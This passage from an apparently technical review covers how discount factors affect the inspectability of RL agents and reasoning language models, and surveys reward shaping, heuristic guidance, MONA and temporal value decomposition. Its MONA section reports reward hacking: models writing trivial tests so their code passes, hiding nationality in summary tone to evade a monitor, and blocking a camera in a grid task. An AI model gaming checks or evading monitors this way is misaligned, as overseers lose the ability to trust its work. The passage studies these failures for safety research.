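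The network stores its plan by place, representing for each square what will happen there next. Bush and colleagues tested whether it also represented the plan by time step ("the action in one step", "the action in two steps" and so on) and found little sign of it. An inspector who wants to read only the next seven steps therefore can't simply cut off the rest of the plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also used γ = 0.97 and measured how far ahead the agent plans. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps in advance with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a causal test on hard puzzles, they changed the planned direction of a box, and the agent followed the change in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The first figure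 is lower partly because the agent does not make pushes that would obviously ruin the puzzle.

The discount factor doesn't explain this depth by itself, so an inspector can't infer from γ alone how far ahead a network plans. At γ = 0.97 the mean horizon is 33 steps, but a reward 50 steps away keeps 22 per cent of its weight, and the ε-horizon for 1 per cent is 152 steps. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so the whole puzzle lies within that horizon. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a smaller network at the same discount factor, with one layer that runs once per move, and its plan was less accurate for distant moves.

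In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the larger network builds its plan. They sorted its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 that mark where a box or the agent will move in a given direction. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The plan grows a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and remove the dead end.

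The network uses the same weights to extend a path at every square, so a path of 30 squares needs more repetitions than a path of five but no additional mechanism. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. This is good evidence that looking further ahead doesn't always require a more complicated computation. The network does, however, have separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away, for instance when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. A network with a short horizon might not need these channels, but nobody seems to have checked.

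The channels don't appear to contain discounted rewards either. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it stores a higher value for them.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also describe a behaviour that upcoming rewards can't explain. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which would look like a mistake to someone who considered only nearby rewards, because every step reduces its reward by 0.1. They argue that it does this to gain time to compute its plan, which improves about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps before its first move removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.

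Neither group reports comparing discount factors. Their work shows that researchers can find and change a fairly long plan inside a small network, but not whether a shorter plan would be easier to find. A fair test would need puzzles that both short-horizon and long-horizon agents can solve, so retraining at γ = 0.5 wouldn't be enough. In the 2024 set-up, finishing a puzzle earns 10 and placing a box earns 1. At a distance of 30 steps, the final reward is worth about 4 at γ = 0.97 but only a hundred-millionth at γ = 0.5. The short-horizon agent would therefore push a box onto the nearest target even if this made the puzzle unsolvable.

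### Language models that reason in writing

Language models trained to reason seem easier to inspect, since they write out their working. Discounting can shorten this text, as Ayoub and colleagues showed with mathematics problems. If a response contains $K$ reasoning tokens, its reward is

$$\gamma^K r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout. At γ = 0.999, for example, a correct answer earns 0.80 after 218 reasoning tokens and 0.84 after 170. Training also penalised large departures from a recent version of the model, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

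They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with and without discounting:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting (%) | Mean length without → with (tokens) | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | 22% |
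| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | 14% |

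Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, while accuracy changed by at most about 1.4 points in nine of them and rose by more in the other three. These results are partly due to the choice of γ, because the researchers reported the discount factor that gave the shortest responses among those that preserved accuracy on the training problems. With another model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

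The discount factor has a different role here than in the rest of the argument. A lower γ penalizes each additional token, but it can't direct the model towards nearer rewards because the only reward for a correct answer comes at the end. The model still has to reach the same answer and learns to do so in fewer steps.

If the missing tokens repeated earlier steps, the shorter text saves the reader time without losing any information. If they recorded steps that the model now carries out internally, the reader learns less about how the model reached its answer. The reward doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on the answer, the layout and the number of reasoning tokens.

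Ayoub and colleagues found a case where brevity removed necessary information. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out required formatting tags or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from long integers.

By contrast, the circles in Sokoban gave the network time to compute but revealed nothing about its plan to an observer. When Taufeeque and colleagues added a "do nothing" move with a smaller penalty, the network used it instead of many of the circles. Some reasoning tokens may likewise serve mainly as computing time, and a reader would lose no information if those were removed.

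Ayoub and colleagues measured length and accuracy, which can't show whether a short-horizon agent is easier to understand. A direct test would compare models with equal accuracy trained at different discount factors. Researchers could change one written step and see whether the answer changes, or insert an error and count how many readers find it. Even if the text passed both tests, the network would be almost as hard to trace, because writing 170 tokens instead of 218 still takes 170 passes through 7 billion parameters.

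## Ways to keep long-range planning and still inspect it

An agent with a low planning discount factor can still act far-sightedly if its rewards contain information about the distant future. An inspector then has to look for the long-range plan in the rewards. Another approach is to keep the horizon long and split each value by when its rewards will arrive, in which case the inspector has to look for the plan in the parts of each value.

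### A far-sighted agent with a discount factor of zero

Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the optimal values at the evaluation discount. Replace the reward $r$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

$$r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

An agent with γ = 0 maximises the expected value of this number and ignores everything later. For action $a$ in state $s$, the expected value is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma_{\text{eval}}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

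Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q^*$, exactly as the far-sighted optimum does.

For the delivery robot at an evaluation discount of 0.9, the fork is worth 2.45. Going left now earns 1 − 2.45 = −1.45. Going right earns 0, because the discounted value of the door equals the value of the fork. The robot therefore goes right at γ = 0, with the same action gap of 1.45 as at γ = 0.9 in the original task.

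The new expected reward is never above 0, and an optimal action always earns 0. The far-sighted policy is therefore optimal at every planning discount, and its value is 0 in every state. An inspector who examined only the discount factor and the value function would see no sign of planning, because the planning is all in the reward. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' theorem that only one policy is possible at γ = 0, since the theorem assumes a fixed reward while the transitions vary. Here the reward depends on the transitions, and an inspector who knows the reward can identify the far-sighted policy from it.

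The replacement is a special case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. If the agent plans with the same γ, the additions over $n$ steps cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

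If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right vanishes as $n$ grows. Every policy's return from $s_0$ then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies and the optimal policy stay the same even if the potential is badly wrong.

This protection depends on using the same γ in both places. If the planning discount is lower, the additions no longer cancel, and an agent with γ = 0 follows the potential even where it is wrong. Computing $V^*$ also requires solving the original long-horizon task, so a practical method needs a substitute for $V^*$.

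### A heuristic in place of the distant future

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace $V^*$ with a guess, the heuristic $h$. A mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent relies on it. The agent plans with the reward and discount factor

$$\tilde r(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma_{\text{eval}}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma_{\text{eval}}$$

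At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead. Setting $h = 0$ gives the ordinary method of lowering the planning discount. If $h = V^*$, the optimal policy is the same at every λ, because the heuristic supplies a share $1-\lambda$ of the next state's value and the agent's planning supplies the rest.

The heuristic doesn't have to be accurate to help. With an evaluation discount of 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the delivery robot has a planning discount of 0.45. Without a heuristic, going right is worth 0.87, so the robot goes left and collects 1. The robot goes right if the heuristic gives the door any value above 0.22, which is far below the door's true value of 2.73.

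A heuristic that is too high can make the robot choose the wrong direction. Suppose the parcel behind the door is now worth only 1. Going right is then worth 0.82 at the evaluation discount, so the robot should go left. If the heuristic still values the door at 2.73, going right appears to be worth 1.87 at λ = 0.5. The robot keeps choosing wrongly until λ reaches about 0.94, but by then the planning discount is 0.84 and most of the benefit of a short horizon is gone.

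Cheng and colleagues divide the planning loss into regret, which comes from solving the reshaped task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving that task instead of the original. If $h$ is within ε of $V^*$ in every state, after adding any constant to $h$, the bias is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\right)^2\varepsilon$$

At λ = 0.5 this is about 30ε for an evaluation discount of 0.9 and 2,550ε for 0.99. The guarantee is better if no state's heuristic value exceeds what the agent could get by taking one good step and then collecting the next state's heuristic value. The bias then depends only on how much $h$ underestimates the values of states along the optimal path. Overestimates are more dangerous because they attract the agent to states where the heuristic is wrong.

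In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, the heuristic guidance sped up learning, though only slightly in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse solution. Cheng and colleagues wrote the heuristic for one task by hand, using the distance to the goal, and for the other four they trained a network to predict returns from recorded data. In those four, lowering the discount without a heuristic brought no improvement over an agent that started from the same recorded behaviour, so the benefit depended on the information in the heuristic. Potential-based shaping at the full discount did worse than the original reward, possibly because it changed the scale of the rewards and values.

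A heuristic such as distance to the goal is easy to read, but one stored in a neural network may be as hard to read as the value function it replaces. The method also normally raises λ during training, so the agent comes to rely more on its own long-range values, and the heuristic no longer explains the finished agent's choices.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An overseer's judgement can take the place of the heuristic. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, the agent picks the action with the highest

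$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The multi-step kind needs at least two steps that together produce the reward but wouldn't do so alone.

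The paper proves that if the approval equals the expected optimal value of the next state, the agent's policy is optimal for the task's original reward. This is the same as the shaping result without the $-V^*(s)$ term, which never affects the choice of action. The result also shows that myopia alone provides no safety, because if the task's reward is faulty, $V^*$ includes the gains from exploiting the fault, and an agent with γ = 0 will carry out the exploit step by step.

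MONA is safer because the overseer approves actions by predicting whether they will be useful, without observing their consequences. The agent then has no incentive to take the first step of a plan whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand. It can still do better than a human expert. The paper proves that the agent earns at least as much as the expert if the approval is the value of continuing with the expert's policy.

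Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training also rewarded the test-writing step when the code passed, so the model learned to write easy tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. MONA rewarded the test-writing step only with the test score. The MONA-trained model's code received a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

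A second environment tested for hidden messages. A language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Nationality matched the correct decision in every case, and cash flow matched it in 70 per cent. Since a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model from ordinary training exceeded this limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor rarely detected. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced its reward. The model trained with MONA earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its reward.

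The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1, but the episode ended if a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, while the fully myopic agent pushed in one. The approval it received came from a policy that was optimal for a corrected reward, so the overseer in effect knew the intended behaviour. The long-horizon agents received the same approval but still blocked the camera.

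Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox, using a hard cut-off. Longer horizons improved performance when the approval was noisy but made blocking the camera more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could use a longer horizon before it started doing so. To set a safe cut-off, a designer would therefore have to know in advance how many steps the shortest exploit takes, which is rarely possible.

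Most of the reward that MONA agents missed in the last two environments was reward the designers didn't want them to earn: anything above 0.4 in the loan task and the second box in the grid. The experiments therefore don't show how much performance MONA loses when a surprising strategy is actually good. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss, and doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that baffled experts. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

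### Replication and objections

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the results Farquhar and colleagues released for neural network agents in that environment. After ordinary training, agents exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath took these figures from the released data, so this confirms the original results but isn't an independent replication.

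Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and usually failed to complete the task. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The approval score was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking, so the classifiers had to learn what hacking looks like. MONA is most useful for exploits that nobody can recognise, and an experiment with classifiers trained on known exploits doesn't test that case.

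Farquhar and colleagues found one way the protection fails. In the loan task, they based approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because doing so affected the frozen model's decisions. Basing approval on outcomes, even simulated ones, can therefore bring back multi-step exploits.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step either. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.

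Another objection, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Ngo (2020), is that a model trained myopically may still learn to plan internally. They agree that MONA removes only the training incentive for multi-step exploits. A language model may have learned long-range goals in earlier training. In that case, the approvals would still reflect what the overseer expected, but the agent may have acted for other reasons.

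Using MONA can also be hard to justify in practice. Developers who can see a long-range exploit can often correct the reward and avoid MONA's drawbacks, while those who can't see one have little evidence that the drawbacks are worth accepting. Farquhar and colleagues answer that correcting the reward becomes less reliable as agents become more capable, because training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as in the loan task.

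### Splitting a value by time

The other approach keeps the long horizon and divides the value into parts. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can choose a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2.87 after a delay of ten steps. Both are worth 1, so the Q-values don't show that one choice requires waiting. Four methods separate them:

| Method | Reward of 1 now | Reward of 2.87 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-value | 1 | 1 |
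| TD(Δ) with discount factors 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.003, 0.305, 0.692 |
| Fixed-horizon values for 1, 10 and 11 steps | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Temporal reward decomposition: delays 0–4, 5–9, later | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Temporal policy decomposition | small reward at delay 0, probability 1 | large reward at delay 10, probability 1 |

TD(Δ), which *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* credits to Romoff and colleagues (2019), learns the differences between value functions at successive discount factors $\gamma_0 < \gamma_1 < \dots$. Write $V_i$ for the value at $\gamma_i$ and $W_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$ for each difference. The first value plus all the differences gives the value at the highest discount factor. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the next gives, for a fixed policy,

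$$W_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma_i-\gamma_{i-1})V_{i-1}(s') + \gamma_i W_i(s')\big]$$

so the agent can learn each difference from experience. A reward with delay $k$ has weight $\gamma_i^k - \gamma_{i-1}^k$ in $W_i$. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, this weight is 0 for an immediate reward and highest, at 0.71, after about 25 steps. Each difference therefore covers a range of delays, but the ranges overlap, so an inspector learns only roughly when a reward will arrive.

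*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent with separate value functions for ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and the agent learns how much weight to give each one in each state. These weights don't always show how far ahead the agent is looking. In a foraging task, most of the weight went to discount factors that also did well on their own. But in five runs of a task with a large, time-limited reward, the agent gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on their own, even though it collected the large reward in every run. Values also tend to be larger at high discount factors, so a small weight there can still decide the action.

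Subtracting the fixed-horizon values for consecutive horizons, such as 10 and 11 steps, gives exact timing but requires a value for every horizon. De Asis and colleagues also show how to learn only some of these values. For a horizon of 100, learning every tenth value takes 19 operations per step instead of 100, but gives the timing only to within ten steps. The subtraction fails if the agent learns the best action separately for each horizon, because the 10-step and 11-step values may belong to different plans.

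### Predicting rewards and outcomes step by step

Temporal reward decomposition trains a network to output the expected discounted reward for each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for everything later. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, prove that these numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=N}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}\right]$$

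The training target for the delay-$k$ output is the next state's output for delay $k-1$, multiplied by γ. Training only the sum of the outputs doesn't work, because many sets of outputs have the same sum.

In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down to four coins worth 1 each. At γ = 0.95 the values are close, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The decomposition by time step is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. An inspector can see that the total rewards are equal before discounting and that the drone prefers the coins because most of them arrive sooner.

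Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games to produce such outputs. The new agents scored at least as well as the originals (for example, 399 against 387 in Breakout), and training ran about 10 per cent slower. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In Breakout, where a ball breaks bricks, the prediction for the next step depended mainly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. Towers and colleagues gave examples like these but didn't test the explanations on users.

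The agents predicted 40 separate rewards at γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, 67 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the first 40 steps, so the last number would contain most of the discounted value of a steady stream of rewards. Grouping the rewards into 40 blocks of 12 steps would leave less than 1 per cent of the weight in the last number, but the inspector would know each reward's timing only to within 12 steps.

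An expected reward also doesn't show how certain the reward is. If the delivery robot goes right at the fork, its expected rewards before discounting are 0, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on. The 0.75 comes from a one-in-four chance of collecting the parcel worth 3 on that step, but a guaranteed reward of 0.75 would have the same expected value.

Temporal policy decomposition, a method by Ruggeri and colleagues (2025), addresses this by predicting outcomes at each future step instead of only rewards. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if an event of interest happens when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The probability $F_k(s,a)$ that the event happens $k$ steps later under policy π follows from

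$$F_0(s,a) = c(s,a), \qquad F_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

For the robot, the probability of pushing the door is 1 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after three. These numbers describe what the robot will do as well as the reward it will receive. However, the explanation covers only the events that someone chose to track and gives each step's probabilities separately. It might therefore give a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of two rooms without showing whether the agent visits both or only one.

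All these methods predict what will follow from an action, but they don't show how the network chose it. For the Sokoban network described earlier, splitting the value by time could show when the network predicts a box will be placed, but it wouldn't show how the network found the route. The predictions are still useful because an inspector can compare each one with what happens at the predicted step.

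### Where the long-range information sits

| Approach | Where the long-range information sits | Who can read it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with $V^*$ | The reward | Someone who can trace how the reward was calculated | No performance, but the designer must solve the task first |
| Heuristic guidance | The heuristic, and increasingly the agent's own values | Anyone, if the heuristic is a simple rule; otherwise someone who can interpret a network | Performance, if the heuristic is poor and λ stays low |
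| MONA | The overseer's approval | The overseer, and others if the overseer records reasons | Good strategies whose merit the overseer can't foresee |
| TD(Δ) | Differences between value functions | Someone with access to the learned values | Exact timing |
| Fixed-horizon values | A separate value for each horizon | Someone with access to the learned values | Computing time, and any reward beyond the last horizon |
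| Temporal reward decomposition | An expected reward for each step or block | Someone with access to the network's outputs | Detail about late rewards, and how certain each reward is |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Predicted events at each step | Anyone who understands the chosen events | Events that nobody tracked, and links between steps |

A designer could combine the two approaches by asking a MONA overseer to divide each approval into forecasts for particular steps. An inspector could then see which distant benefit justified an action and check whether it occurred. The designer would have to keep the results out of the agent's reward, because approval that depends on outcomes can bring back multi-step exploits.
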